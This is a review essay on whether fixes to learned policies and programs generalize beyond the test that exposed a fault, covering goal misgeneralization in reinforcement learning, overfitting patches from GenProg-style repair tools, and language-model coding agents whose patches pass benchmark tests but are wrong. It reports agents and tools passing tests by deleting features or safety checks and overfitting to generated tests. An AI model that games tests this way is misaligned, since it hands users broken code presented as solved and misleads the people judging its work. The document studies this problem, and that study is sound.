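# Do Human Patches to Learned Policies Generalize, or Only Pass the Test That Revealed the Fault?

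## What it means to fix a learned policy

A learned policy is a rule, acquired by training, that determines what an agent does based on what it observes. The agent may be a game-playing program, a robot, a chatbot or a driverless car. The rule may be a neural network, which is hard to interpret, or a short program that any programmer can follow. A patch is a change people make in response to an observed failure, such as editing a line of the program, adjusting some of the numbers inside the network, or changing the training data.

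A patch usually removes the failure that prompted it, because people tend to check for that failure before they stop working. Its effect on the cause is harder to determine. The agent may have been pursuing the wrong goal all along, and the symptom, meaning the bad behavior someone noticed, may only have been the first visible sign. Software engineers have studied the equivalent problem in ordinary programs since at least 2010, and most of their vocabulary also applies to learned policies.

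### Policies, rewards and tests

Many policies come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) writes a policy as a function π from states to actions, and the reward for taking action a in state s as R(s, a). Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

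The reward function is the designer's statement of the goal, but training applies it only to situations that come up during training. Those situations and their frequencies make up the training distribution. This can be quite different from the deployment distribution, which is what the agent meets in use.

A test puts the agent or program in a chosen situation and judges what it does. A test suite is a set of tests, and the test oracle is whatever does the judging, such as a known right answer, a reward function or a person watching. Oracles can be wrong. *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an addition routine that subtracts whenever its first number is 10. A tool that generates tests from the program's current behavior will record 2 as the expected answer for 10 and 8, and a patch that adds correctly will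 then fail that test.

### A wrong goal and a lack of skill

Suppose a robot carries parcels in a building with two destinations, a lab and an office. Its designers want each parcel to go to the room on its label, and their reward function pays for exactly that. As it happens, every lab parcel in training comes in a heavy red box and every office parcel in a light white one. Training produces this policy:

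```
if the box is red:   go to the lab
otherwise:           go to the office
```

The policy earns full reward in training. Some weeks into service, a light red box arrives with an office label, and the robot takes it to the lab by the shortest route. This is a goal error, because the policy competently pursues something other than what its designers intended. Getting stuck on a waxed floor would have been a failure of skill.

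Researchers call the mechanism goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated it in CoinRun, a platform game, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put it somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as well as before.

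One agent can fail in both ways. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, used an agent that had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it faithfully and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe the reward. An agent acting at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, so competence made the result worse. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, make the same point about agents that plan, which will plan more competently toward the wrong goal if they have a better model of the world. A patch that applies the ordinary remedies for poor performance may therefore do nothing for a goal error, or may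 make it worse.

"Goal" here describes a pattern in behavior. Shah and colleagues require only that observers can view the behavior as solving some task well and that the agent is able to do the intended task. They do not require an inner representation of a goal or a "desire" to pursue it. Under this definition, several goals may fit the same behavior. The CoinRun agent might have been heading right or heading for the tall wall beside the coin, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favor "right." *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) goes further, arguing that nobody can yet show conclusively that these systems learned a wrong goal, and that outside the laboratory a wrong goal will often look like incompetence. That warning seems fair, but it matters less for the question of patches, since one can study how a patched policy behaves across many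 situations without settling what is going on inside it.

Training can let the color rule through even when the reward function is right, if color and label seldom disagree. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that the parcels can illustrate. Suppose each delivery earns a reward between 0 and 1, and color and label disagree for a fraction α of the training parcels. A robot that always goes by color then earns at most α less per parcel, on average, than the best policy. Real training never finds the exact optimum. If it settles for any policy within ε of the best, it can settle for the color rule whenever α ≤ ε.

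The theorem shows that training *can* end up with the color rule, but not how often it will. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues improved the agent's behavior a lot by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels. In a maze game where the target was a piece of cheese, they varied the cheese's position within a region in one corner, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

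### Three patches that pass the same test

The light red box with the office label is the revealing test, the case that exposed the failure and prompted the repair. Three engineers each propose a patch.

- **Exception patch.** Red boxes with office labels now go to the office. The rest of the policy stays as it was.
- **Color-blind patch.** The engineer hides color from the robot and trains it again on the old parcels. Weight predicted the destination in those parcels just as well as color did, so the new policy sends heavy boxes to the lab and light ones to the office.
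- **Label patch.** The robot goes to the room on the label.

All three take the troublesome box to the office and handle the training parcels. Two colors, two weights and two labels make only eight kinds of parcel, so in this example we can check them all.

| Box | Label | Unpatched | Exception patch | Color-blind patch | Label patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, heavy (in training) | Lab | right | right | right | right |
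| White, light (in training) | Office | right | right | right | right |
| Red, light (revealing test) | Office | wrong | right | right | right |
| Red, heavy | Office | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| White, light | Lab | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| White, heavy | Lab | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| Red, light | Lab | right | right | wrong | right |
| White, heavy | Office | right | right | wrong | right |

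*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) calls a patch plausible if it gives the right output on every test in the suite. A correct patch produces the intended behavior in all the situations that matter, tested or not. An overfitting patch is plausible but not correct. By these definitions, all three patches are plausible and only the label patch is correct. Whether the label patch is correct still depends on which situations matter, so someone would have to reassess it if the building gained a third room.

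The color-blind patch's author identified the cue that the policy wrongly relied on and removed it. Yet the patched robot gets four of the eight kinds of parcel right, as many as the unpatched one, because it gained two and lost two. The losses are regressions, behavior that worked before the patch and fails after it. Yu and colleagues divide overfitting into incomplete fixing, where some inputs that triggered the bug still trigger it, and regression introduction. The color-blind patch has both problems, while the exception patch has only incomplete fixing. *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?* (Gu, Barr and colleagues, 2010) had already drawn much the same distinction for fixes written by people, under the names coverage and disruption.

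Catching an overfitting patch requires tests that its author did not work from. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues call these held-out tests, a term borrowed from machine learning. They must have played no part in writing, choosing or tuning the patch. But a held-out test is not necessarily useful. For example, every policy in the table would pass a test on a thousand new white, light office parcels.

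On those thousand parcels, the intended goal and the mistaken one always call for the same action. A discriminating test is one on which they call for different actions. In a formal version by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a situation fails to distinguish two goals if every policy that is optimal there for the mistaken goal is also optimal for the intended one. Because the definition applies to a pair of goals, a test can distinguish the intended goal from one mistaken goal but not from another, which is how the color-blind patch passed. The revealing test separates "follow the label" from "follow the color," but the box was light and bound for the office, so "follow the weight" also gave the right answer. A white, light box with a lab label would have exposed both bad patches.

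Finding such a box is easy here because the table lists all the possibilities. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) remark in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* that goal errors are hard to detect because the tests have to differ substantially from training. The tests also have to differ in the right respect, so whoever designs them has to guess what the mistaken goal might be.

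### What program repair offers, and where the comparison strains

Automated program repair is a useful comparison because it shows what passing tests can and cannot establish. Qi and colleagues studied GenProg and two related tools that use the generate-and-validate approach. Such a tool starts with a program and a test suite that includes at least one failing test. It generates many slightly modified versions of the program, runs the tests on each, and accepts a version that passes them all.

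A toy program from Yu and colleagues shows how a patch can pass every test and still be wrong. The program should add 1 to whole numbers from 1 to 7 and subtract 1 from all others, but a faulty condition makes it stop adding after 4. A patch that adds 1 to everything from 1 to 9 passes four tests, on the inputs 0, 1, 7 and 10. It repairs 5, 6 and 7 but breaks 8 and 9. The same problem arises beyond toy examples. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces* (Long and Rinard, 2016) examined the sets of candidate patches available to two repair tools and found typically at most one correct patch per defect, while wrong patches that passed every test were usually orders of magnitude more common. People do not pick patches at random from such a set, so the ratio does not directly measure how often they choose a wrong one, but it does show how little the tests rule out by themselves.

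The comparison is imperfect in three respects, one of which is the specification. Engineers write code from specifications, whereas an algorithm trains a network from data, as *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) observes. *ComPass* (2026), a work on judging machine-made patches, counts a plausible patch as correct if it is semantically equivalent to the developer's intended fix. Learned policies seldom have such a fix to serve as a reference. The difference is one of degree, since test suites are incomplete specifications too, and in a game like CoinRun the reward function can still show whether the agent reached the coin, wherever it lies. Outside games, the reward may be least reliable in the unusual situations that distinguish one goal from another, a problem that Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge and set aside.

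A policy's actions also affect which situations it meets next. In a small grid game, Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields available that destroy a monster on contact. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always around. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering shields, so it collected fewer apples. The error appeared in a situation that the agent's own success had created. In another game, an agent learned to chop trees so well that it cleared almost the whole forest, and it earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. Patching an addition routine doesn't change the inputs it gets, but a patched policy may reach states that the old policy never did, so checking it against recordings of the old policy's behavior is not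 enough.

A fault is also harder to locate in a network than in a program, where one can often point to a faulty line. Even a simple network has thousands of weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and a mistaken goal may be spread across many of them. Sohn and colleagues ask whether a misbehaving network can be said to contain a "fault" at all, but decline to answer. They also warn that retraining may not remove the bad behavior and may damage good behavior. A reviewer learns almost nothing about what a patch does from a list of altered weights, and so has to rely more heavily on tests.

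### Two expectations about people

Readable policies ought to remove that last difficulty, which gives hope that people who can read a policy will repair the cause of a fault. Kohler and colleagues argue that the opacity of neural networks makes wrong goals harder to detect and correct. Their system, INTERPRETER, trains a compact decision tree to imitate a network, then turns the tree into a Python program of nested if-else statements that experts can edit. With 64 nodes, these programs matched or beat the original networks on six of eight Atari games, so a policy can be readable without losing much performance. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a Pong agent that could place its paddle by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, and they describe this behavior as "easily corrected" in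 a policy open to inspection. Research on software gives some support as well. Qi and colleagues report that human patches, unlike the tool-generated ones in their study, are typically correct, and conclude that producing correct patches takes information beyond a passing test suite.

A pessimist would expect people, like repair tools, to stop when the failing test passes. Gu and colleagues describe programmers who rerun the program on the input that triggered the bug, see no error and, "hurried and overburdened as they usually are," move on to the next task. Smith and colleagues found that novice programmers repairing their own code also overfit to the tests, and that automated tools did no worse than the novices.

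Both expectations could be partly right. An engineer who reads "if the box is red" learns which cue the policy uses. But the program has no line about weight, so the engineer can't tell from reading it that weight will take over once color is gone. If the optimistic expectation holds, patches written by people who can read the policy should pass held-out discriminating tests with few regressions elsewhere, whereas if the pessimistic one holds, they should pass the revealing test but fail the held-out ones. Since patches should pass the revealing test in either case, that result alone can't show which expectation is right.

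## Automated repair tools whose patches passed the tests and were wrong

People who patch a program usually know something about its purpose. Early repair tools had little more than a test suite to guide them, and as of 2015 they had achieved only limited success. Tools built on language models now do much better, although in a recent comparison on 835 bugs, between a seventh and a third of their patches that passed the tests were wrong.

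### How GenProg searches for a patch

GenProg, the best known of the early generate-and-validate tools, repairs programs written in C. The tests that a program already passes represent behavior to keep, and the failing ones represent the bug. As Smith and colleagues describe it, the search goes like this:

1. GenProg runs the tests and notes which parts of the program execute in each one. It will only change parts that execute in a failing test.
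2. It creates a population of random variants by deleting pieces of code or copying in pieces from elsewhere in the program. The assumption is that programs repeat themselves, so logic that has a bug in one place probably exists in a correct form in another.
3. It runs the tests on every variant and computes a score, which is a weighted count of the tests passed.
4. It picks some of the variants at random, favoring high scores, then combines and alters them to make the next population.
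5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until a variant passes every test or time runs out. If it has found a patch, it strips out any edits that the patch can do without.

Two related tools, RSRepair and AE, differ mainly in how they search. RSRepair (Smith and colleagues use its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair) tries single random edits and drops a candidate as soon as it fails a test, while AE searches deterministically.

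The score is this procedure's only link to what the program is supposed to do. If only one test uses a feature, and that test passes once the feature is deleted, then deleting the feature earns the same score as repairing it.

### From 55 repairs to two

In 2012, GenProg's developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects in real software, including the PHP interpreter and the image library libtiff. Qi and colleagues ran the patched programs on the test suites' inputs and checked whether the outputs were correct. For 37 of the 55 defects, no patch gave the right outputs even on those inputs. The other 18 had a plausible patch, meaning one that gave the right outputs on those inputs, but only two had a correct patch. The other tools had similarly poor results.

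| Tool | Defects attempted | Reported as fixed | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali (described below) | 105 | n/a | 27 | 3 |

The fall from 55 to 18 came from faulty test oracles. For libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only the exit code, the number a program returns when it stops (0 means nothing went wrong). A patched tool could write a garbled image, exit normally and pass. GenProg accepted 155 libtiff patches with these tests, and 137 gave wrong outputs on the suite's own inputs.

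In the PHP setup, the script that ran the tests was written in PHP, and the test harness ran it on the patched interpreter, so a patch could affect its own test result. The harness also ignored the part of the exit status that records a crash, so a patch that broke the interpreter badly enough to crash the script could count as a success.

The fall from 18 to two, by contrast, involved patches that did pass their tests. GenProg often produced several patches for one defect, and Qi and colleagues found that 104 of its 110 plausible patches were equivalent to a single deletion. These patches removed a statement or block, or inserted a return or exit that kept later code from running. Typically, one test exercised a faulty feature that no other test used, and the patch made the test pass by disabling the feature. One patch to the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary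 files.

The tools were especially prone to removing safety checks. In libtiff, a faulty check against integer overflow fired when it shouldn't. The test suite covered that case but had no test in which the check needed to fire. GenProg's patches passed by removing the check, which brought back an old security hole that let a remote attacker run their own code.

Qi and colleagues built a tool called Kali, which only removes functionality, to find out how much deletion alone could achieve. Kali can force an if-condition to be always true or always false, insert an early return, or remove a statement. It tries these edits in a fixed order on the 500 statements most likely to be involved in the defect. It produced plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for three, at least as many as any of the other tools. GenProg's more elaborate search therefore gave it no advantage on these defects.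 Qi and colleagues don't recommend Kali for fixing bugs, but they note that its patches, even when wrong, can help locate the fault because they often pick out the exact lines that need to change.

### Why stronger tests produced no patches

Qi and colleagues tried to get better patches by repairing the test scripts, adding a test to expose each wrong patch, and rerunning GenProg with the same random seeds. It produced 13 new patches for two of the defects, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, GenProg produced no patches.

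They offer two possible explanations. One is that the search space, the set of all patches the tool could in principle generate, contained no correct patch for these defects. A later tool, SPR, has a richer space that includes correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and only three of those patches are also in GenProg's space. The other is that GenProg could not find the correct patches that were in its space. For most of the defects, the unpatched program failed only one test. A partial repair would score no better than the unpatched program, so the scores could not guide the search toward a correct patch.

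Both could be true, but the SPR figures suggest that the first matters more. GenProg had already found correct patches for two defects, so a better search over the same space would probably have gained little. Adding tests can filter out wrong patches, but it can't help a tool find a correct patch that its search space doesn't contain. The same limit would apply to the parcel robot if it had no way of reading labels. An engineer would have to add a sensor before making the label patch, however thorough the tests were.

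Later experiments with adding tests during the search have had mixed results. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies and benchmarks on whether patches are correct. In one, Yu and colleagues added automatically generated tests to a repair tool called Nopol. Regressions decreased in 16 of 19 relevant cases, but incomplete fixes improved in only two cases and got worse in two others. That pattern makes sense if the generated tests take their expected answers from the unpatched program, as the test for the faulty addition routine did. In another study in the review, larger test suites reduced overfitting but could also reduce the number of correct fixes, because running more tests left less time to search.

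### Judging patches with a second test suite

Qi and colleagues had to analyze each patch to decide whether it was correct. Smith and colleagues wanted a measure that did not depend on anyone's judgment, so they used programs small enough to test thoroughly in two independent ways. Their 998 buggy programs came from an introductory C course, where students had submitted them while working on six short assignments. The instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long.

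Each assignment had two test suites, each with six to ten tests. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements, dividing the possible inputs into classes and choosing an input from each. The other came mostly from KLEE, a program that generates test inputs, and covered every branch of the instructor's solution. The repair tools worked from one suite, and the researchers held out the other.

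For the main experiment, Smith and colleagues used the 778 programs that passed some of the instructor's tests and failed others. They gave each tool all of the instructor's tests or a random 25%, 50% or 75% of them, and made 20 attempts per program at each level. GenProg patched about 60% of the programs at least once, and TrpAutoRepair 57%. For both tools, the median patch passed 75% of the held-out KLEE tests; the mean was 69% for GenProg and 72% for TrpAutoRepair. The held-out suites were small, so the median patch failed about two tests.

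Patches generalized better when the tools were given more of the test suite. The trend was statistically significant for both tools, though Smith and colleagues caution that none of the relationships they found explained much of the variation.

The origin of the tests seems to have mattered more. When the researchers swapped the suites, giving the tools the KLEE tests and judging the patches by the instructor's tests, the patches did much worse. Each direction of the comparison judged patches with a different suite, so part of the difference could arise because the instructor's tests were harder to pass. Still, the KLEE suite was a poor guide for repair even though it reached every branch of a correct solution, which is a reason to be cautious about coverage figures. The instructor's tests followed distinctions in the task that a correct patch has to respect.

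Patches could also make programs worse. With TrpAutoRepair, the more tests a program initially passed, the more likely its patch was to break more held-out tests than it fixed, and many patched programs were worse than the originals. With GenProg, results improved as the initial pass rate rose, but only from a net loss to roughly no net change at a 75% pass rate, and they barely improved above that. So neither tool helped nearly correct programs much. A trained policy is usually nearly correct when someone patches it, because it handles most situations well and has shown one fault, so a bad patch could break a lot of good behavior.

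Small patches may not be safer than larger ones, even though a small edit has less room for special treatment of the test cases. When Smith and colleagues switched off the step in which GenProg trims its patches, they found no detectable difference in overfitting. The deletions that Qi and colleagues cataloged also suggest this, since removing one line is about as small as an edit can be.

Combining patches also did little to help. For each program with at least three GenProg patches, Smith and colleagues ran all the patched versions on each input and returned the most common answer. These combined programs did no better than programs with a single patch. Combining TrpAutoRepair's patches brought a negligible improvement when the tool had worked from the KLEE tests. They conclude that patches generated from a good test suite were too similar for voting to improve on them.

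### The median of three numbers

One of the assignments asked for a function that returns the median, or middle value, of three numbers. A student's unfinished version, rewritten here in a more compact notation, worked like this:

```
if a == b or a == c or b < a < c or c < a < b:   return a
if b == c or a < b < c or c < b < a:             return b
if a < c < b:                                    return c
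```

This program handles five of the six possible orders of three different numbers. When b < c < a, it reaches the end without returning an answer. It failed one of the six KLEE tests and one of the instructor's seven.

Smith and colleagues gave GenProg the KLEE tests to work from. One run produced this patch, which drops a condition from the first line and adds a new second line:

```
if a == b or a == c or c < a < b:                return a
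if b < a:                                        return c
if b == c or a < b < c or c < b < a:             return b
if a < c < b:                                    return c
```

The new line supplies the missing answer, but it applies whenever b is less than a, even when c is not the middle value. Another run, with the same program and tests but a different random seed, kept the student's conditions and made the program return c if it reached the end. The table shows how all three versions handle the six orders of a, b and c.

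| Order | KLEE test (used for repair) | Instructor's test (held out) | Student's program | Patch with the new second line | Patch that returns c at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a < b < c | 0, 2, 3 | 2, 6, 8 | right | right | right |
| a < c < b | 0, 2, 1 | 2, 8, 6 | right | right | right |
| b < a < c | none | 6, 2, 8 | right | wrong | right |
| c < a < b | none | 6, 8, 2 | right | right | right |
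| b < c < a | 2, 0, 1 | 8, 2, 6 | no answer | right | right |
| c < b < a | none | 8, 6, 2 | right | wrong | right |

The remaining tests, three from KLEE and one from the instructor, contain repeated numbers, and every version passes them. Both patches therefore pass all six KLEE tests. The patch with the new second line fails two of the instructor's seven tests, while the unpatched program fails one.

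This patch passed the KLEE suite because half of the suite's tests contain repeated numbers and only one test, with inputs 2, 0 and 1, has b less than a. In that test, c happens to be the right answer. The patch would have failed any test with b < a < c, such as 6, 2, 8.

The patch that returns c at the end is correct for every possible input. Smith and colleagues describe the student's equality checks, which it keeps, as incorrect, but the checks do no harm because if two of three numbers are equal, the median is always that number. GenProg had no basis for preferring this patch. Each run stopped when it found a patch that passed all six tests, so the random seed determined whether the user got a correct program or one that was worse than the original.

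### Repair by language models

Those results come from older tools, and progress since then was not immediate. Wu and colleagues cite a later collection of 1,988 plausible patches from a tool called PraPR, of which only 83 were labeled "correct." Today's tools use a language model to write the patch, usually after it has read the surrounding code, and many let the model run tests and revise its work.

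The usual benchmark for Java is Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source projects, each with the developers' tests and their eventual fix. Su, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran two repair agents on 835 of these bugs, each with two different models. They also tested their own add-on, BRIEF, which collects documentation, failing tests and nearby code. A model turns this material into a written plan of what the repair must achieve, and a separate call to the same model checks the plan against the material before the agent gets it. They compared the plausible patches with the developers' fixes and inspected by hand any that were not equivalent in form.

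| Agent and model | Plausible | Correct | Share of plausible patches that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 77 | 66 | 14% |
| The same with BRIEF | 238 | 204 | 14% |
| RepairAgent, GPT-6-Luna | 74 | 59 | 20% |
| The same with BRIEF | 336 | 256 | 24% |
| ReinFix, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 288 | 192 | 33% |
| The same with BRIEF | 385 | 309 | 20% |
| ReinFix, GPT-6-Luna | 293 | 203 | 31% |
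| The same with BRIEF | 407 | 327 | 20% |

Between 67% and 86% of the plausible patches were correct, compared with two defects out of 18 for GenProg. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ in language and probably in difficulty, but these differences are unlikely to explain most of such a large gap.

A better tool can still produce more wrong patches. With RepairAgent and GPT-6-Luna, BRIEF raised the number of correct repairs from 59 to 256, but wrong patches that passed the tests also rose, from 15 to 80. A team that merged every passing patch would have merged about five times as many wrong ones as before. With ReinFix, however, wrong patches fell somewhat as correct ones increased.

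Su and colleagues also removed BRIEF's sources of information one at a time, using RepairAgent and GPT-6-Luna. Without the documentation, the number of plausible patches fell from 336 to 172, and the share of them that were wrong rose from 24% to 34%. Without the failing tests, the number fell to 107, but the share that were wrong barely changed, at about 23%. These runs succeeded on different sets of bugs, so the percentages are only suggestive. They fit Qi and colleagues' view that correct patches require information beyond a passing test suite. Documentation states what the code is for, and GenProg lacked that information.

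A model's training data may include the developers' fixes for old public bugs, so Su and colleagues also tested the agents on 41 Java bugs newer than DeepSeek-V3.2. Between 24% and 38% of the plausible patches were wrong, depending on the agent and whether it used BRIEF. Each percentage is based on 21 patches or fewer, which is too few to show whether the problem is worse on new bugs.

Among patches that pass the tests, the share that are wrong is similar for models used without an agent. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the faulty functions from 832 Defects4J bugs and let them answer once, with no tools. Depending on the model and the prompt, 21% to 56% of the attempts passed the developers' tests. They inspected a sample of 812 repairs and judged 72.7% faulty, and about a sixth of the faulty ones had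 passed every test. Since any patch that failed a test counted as faulty, these figures imply that about 30% of the passing patches in the sample were wrong.

One of Cai and colleagues' examples closely resembles the exception patch for the parcel robot. In a charting program, copying a series of data points failed when the series was empty, because the copying routine received a range from 0 to −1. The developers changed copying so that it duplicates the object and its underlying data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 added a special case for empty series but otherwise kept the old routine. Its patch passed all the developers' tests, but Cai and colleagues classify it as overfitting because it avoids the noticed failure without providing the copying behavior the developers intended.

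### Coding agents and tests they do not get to see

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, consists of 500 tasks drawn from problem reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report and the project's code and has to produce a patch. The benchmark checks the patch using tests that come from the developers' own fix and are withheld from the agent. Many wrong patches still pass, although passing these tests should be stronger evidence of a correct patch than passing GenProg's, which were not held out.

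Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 passing patches from three agents. The benchmark ran only the test files that the developers had changed in their fix. When the researchers ran all of the projects' tests, 68 patches (7.8%) failed. They then had a language model write tests to distinguish each patch from the developers' fix, and found that 260 patches (29.6%) behaved differently.

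Wang and colleagues inspected 77 patches with such a difference and found that 22 were certainly wrong and four were right. They could not decide about the other 51, and they note that many of the problem reports are vague. From the certain cases, they estimate that 11% of all passing patches are incorrect, which inflated the agents' success rates by about six percentage points. The true share of incorrect patches could be much higher, because the estimate counts every undecided case as acceptable.

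One of the wrong patches resembles the libtiff case. In SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, creating a point with automatic evaluation switched off raised an error about imaginary coordinates, even when the coordinates were real. The check used the imaginary part of each coordinate as its condition, and with evaluation off that always counted as true, whatever the number. The developers fixed the check so that it tests whether the imaginary part is known to be nonzero. The agent's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off, which removes the false error but also lets through points that have imaginary coordinates.

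Agents can also overfit to generated tests. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues on 449 tasks, a separate tool generated tests from the problem report. Of the initial patches that passed these tests, 50 of 229 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 of 176 by GPT-4o failed the benchmark's hidden evaluation. After the models used the generated tests to revise their patches, 22 more patches from each model passed those tests, but the number of passing patches that failed the hidden evaluation also rose, by 14 for Claude and 13 for GPT-4o. These models are old now, and the result applies to one way of revising patches. As in GenProg, though, the same tests guided the search and determined which patches were accepted.

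Tougher tests for the benchmark suggest that the problem is larger than Wang and colleagues estimated. *SWE-ABS* (2026) presents a method for generating such tests, and Wu and colleagues report that they rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches (about 20%). The top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). In a manual analysis of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed edge cases.

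Tougher tests can also be wrong. For 53 of the 500 tasks, *SWE-ABS* produced tests that required incidental details of the developers' fix, so a valid alternative would have failed, and it revised or removed those tests before the main count. OpenAI makes a similar complaint about tests taken from open-source projects, which developers write to check one specific change rather than to accept every good solution. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes its own *SWE-bench Verified* results, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page.

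Scores on such a benchmark can therefore be too low for some tasks and too high for others. But if we assume the rejections are correct, further valid tests can lower a score but not raise it. *Decided or Open?* (2026) points out that a leaderboard that counts every unrefuted patch as a success reports the score that would be right if all of those patches were correct.

Developers apply a stricter standard than any of these tests. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, because they approved only 68% of the human patches in the study, even though the projects had merged all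 of those years before. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to feedback.

Many of the objections concerned style and project conventions, so this rate doesn't measure how often the patches behaved wrongly. Other patches broke unrelated code or failed to solve the reported problem. METR found that patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the benchmark's tests far more often than those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases in which a patch passed the tests and didn't work.

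## Fixes written by human programmers

People also overfit, writing patches that pass the available tests but turn out to be wrong. A 2011 study found that at least one in seven fixes for bugs found in operating systems after release was incorrect. In a later experiment, professional engineers repaired unfamiliar programs, and more than a third of their patches failed review.

### Students who could not see the tests

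The students who wrote the buggy programs that Smith and colleagues gave to GenProg later repaired them, so their fixes can be compared with GenProg's. About 200 students took the course. They could submit an assignment as often as they liked before the deadline, and each time they learned how many of the instructor's tests had been run and how many had passed, but they never saw the tests. The grade depended on how many tests the last submission passed, so a student who passed them all had little reason to keep looking for mistakes.

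Smith and colleagues treated each student's last submission as a human patch and ran it on the held-out KLEE tests. The students' patches often failed some of these tests too, and their results varied more than the tools'. The difference between students and tools was not statistically significant, and even its direction is slightly unclear, because the students have a higher mean and median than either tool in the paper's text, but GenProg has the best mean in a chart caption.

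This is weak evidence that students and tools are equally good. Some students may have run out of time and left programs that still failed the instructor's tests. Those repairs would be unfinished rather than overfitted, whereas the researchers counted a tool's patch only if it passed every test the tool had. But the result suggests that hiding the tests is not enough to prevent overfitting, because students who couldn't write special cases for inputs they had never seen could still stop before their programs were fully correct.

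The student who wrote the faulty median function did better than GenProg's worse patch. In the same compact notation as before, the student's final version was:

```
if b <= a <= c or c <= a <= b:   return a
if a < b <= c or c <= b < a:     return b
if a < c < b or b < c < a:       return c
```

Each line gives the two orders in which one number lies between the others. The student had discarded the old equality checks and worked from the definition of "median", while GenProg had only six examples. This supports Qi and colleagues' view that human patches are typically correct because people use more than the tests. They add that a test suite can be good enough for developers but unsuitable for a tool that works with less context. However, their research questions concerned the tools, so "typically correct" is an observation about the human patches they saw, not a measured rate.

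Novices' results may also be a poor guide to how professionals perform. In *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?*, Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues (2017) ran a pilot with five graduate students who rated their own C programming as advanced or expert. The students produced a total of five patches in a day of debugging. Professionals in the main experiment worked through 27 bugs in an average of 21.5 hours.

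### Professional fixes in released software

In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues sampled fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a mature commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and had affected users. According to *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a blog summary of the study, almost half of the mistakes were serious enough to cause crashes, hangs, corrupted data or security problems.

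Developers did worst on concurrency bugs, getting 39% of the fixes wrong. These bugs arise when parts of a program run at the same time and interfere with each other. They may appear only under particular timings, so if the failing test passes on a rerun, that is poor evidence that the bug is gone.

Gu and colleagues looked for bad fixes in three Java projects, Ant, AspectJ and Rhino, by reading the comments on bugs that developers had marked as fixed and later reopened. Reopened bugs made up 4% to 7.25% of all bugs. Bad fixes caused 66% of the reopenings in Ant, 73% in AspectJ and 80% in Rhino. Some programmers admitted their mistakes in the comments ("Oops, missed one code path"). Across the whole Apache database, bad fixes and duplicate reports of them accounted for 9% of 31,201 bugs. This is lower than Yin and colleagues' rates, but it is a share of all bug reports rather than of fixes,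 and it excludes bad fixes that never led to a reopened bug.

Another approach is to count bugs that took more than one attempt to fix. An, Khomh and Adams (2014), in *Supplementary Bug Fixes vs. Re-opened Bugs*, searched the version histories of five open-source projects for bugs with more than one fixing commit (a recorded change to the code). Such bugs made up 17.2% to 26.9% of resolved bugs in four projects and 10.3% in WebKit, where many commit messages did not identify the bug. The earlier study they were repeating had found 22.5% to 32.8% in Mozilla and two parts of the Eclipse programming environment.

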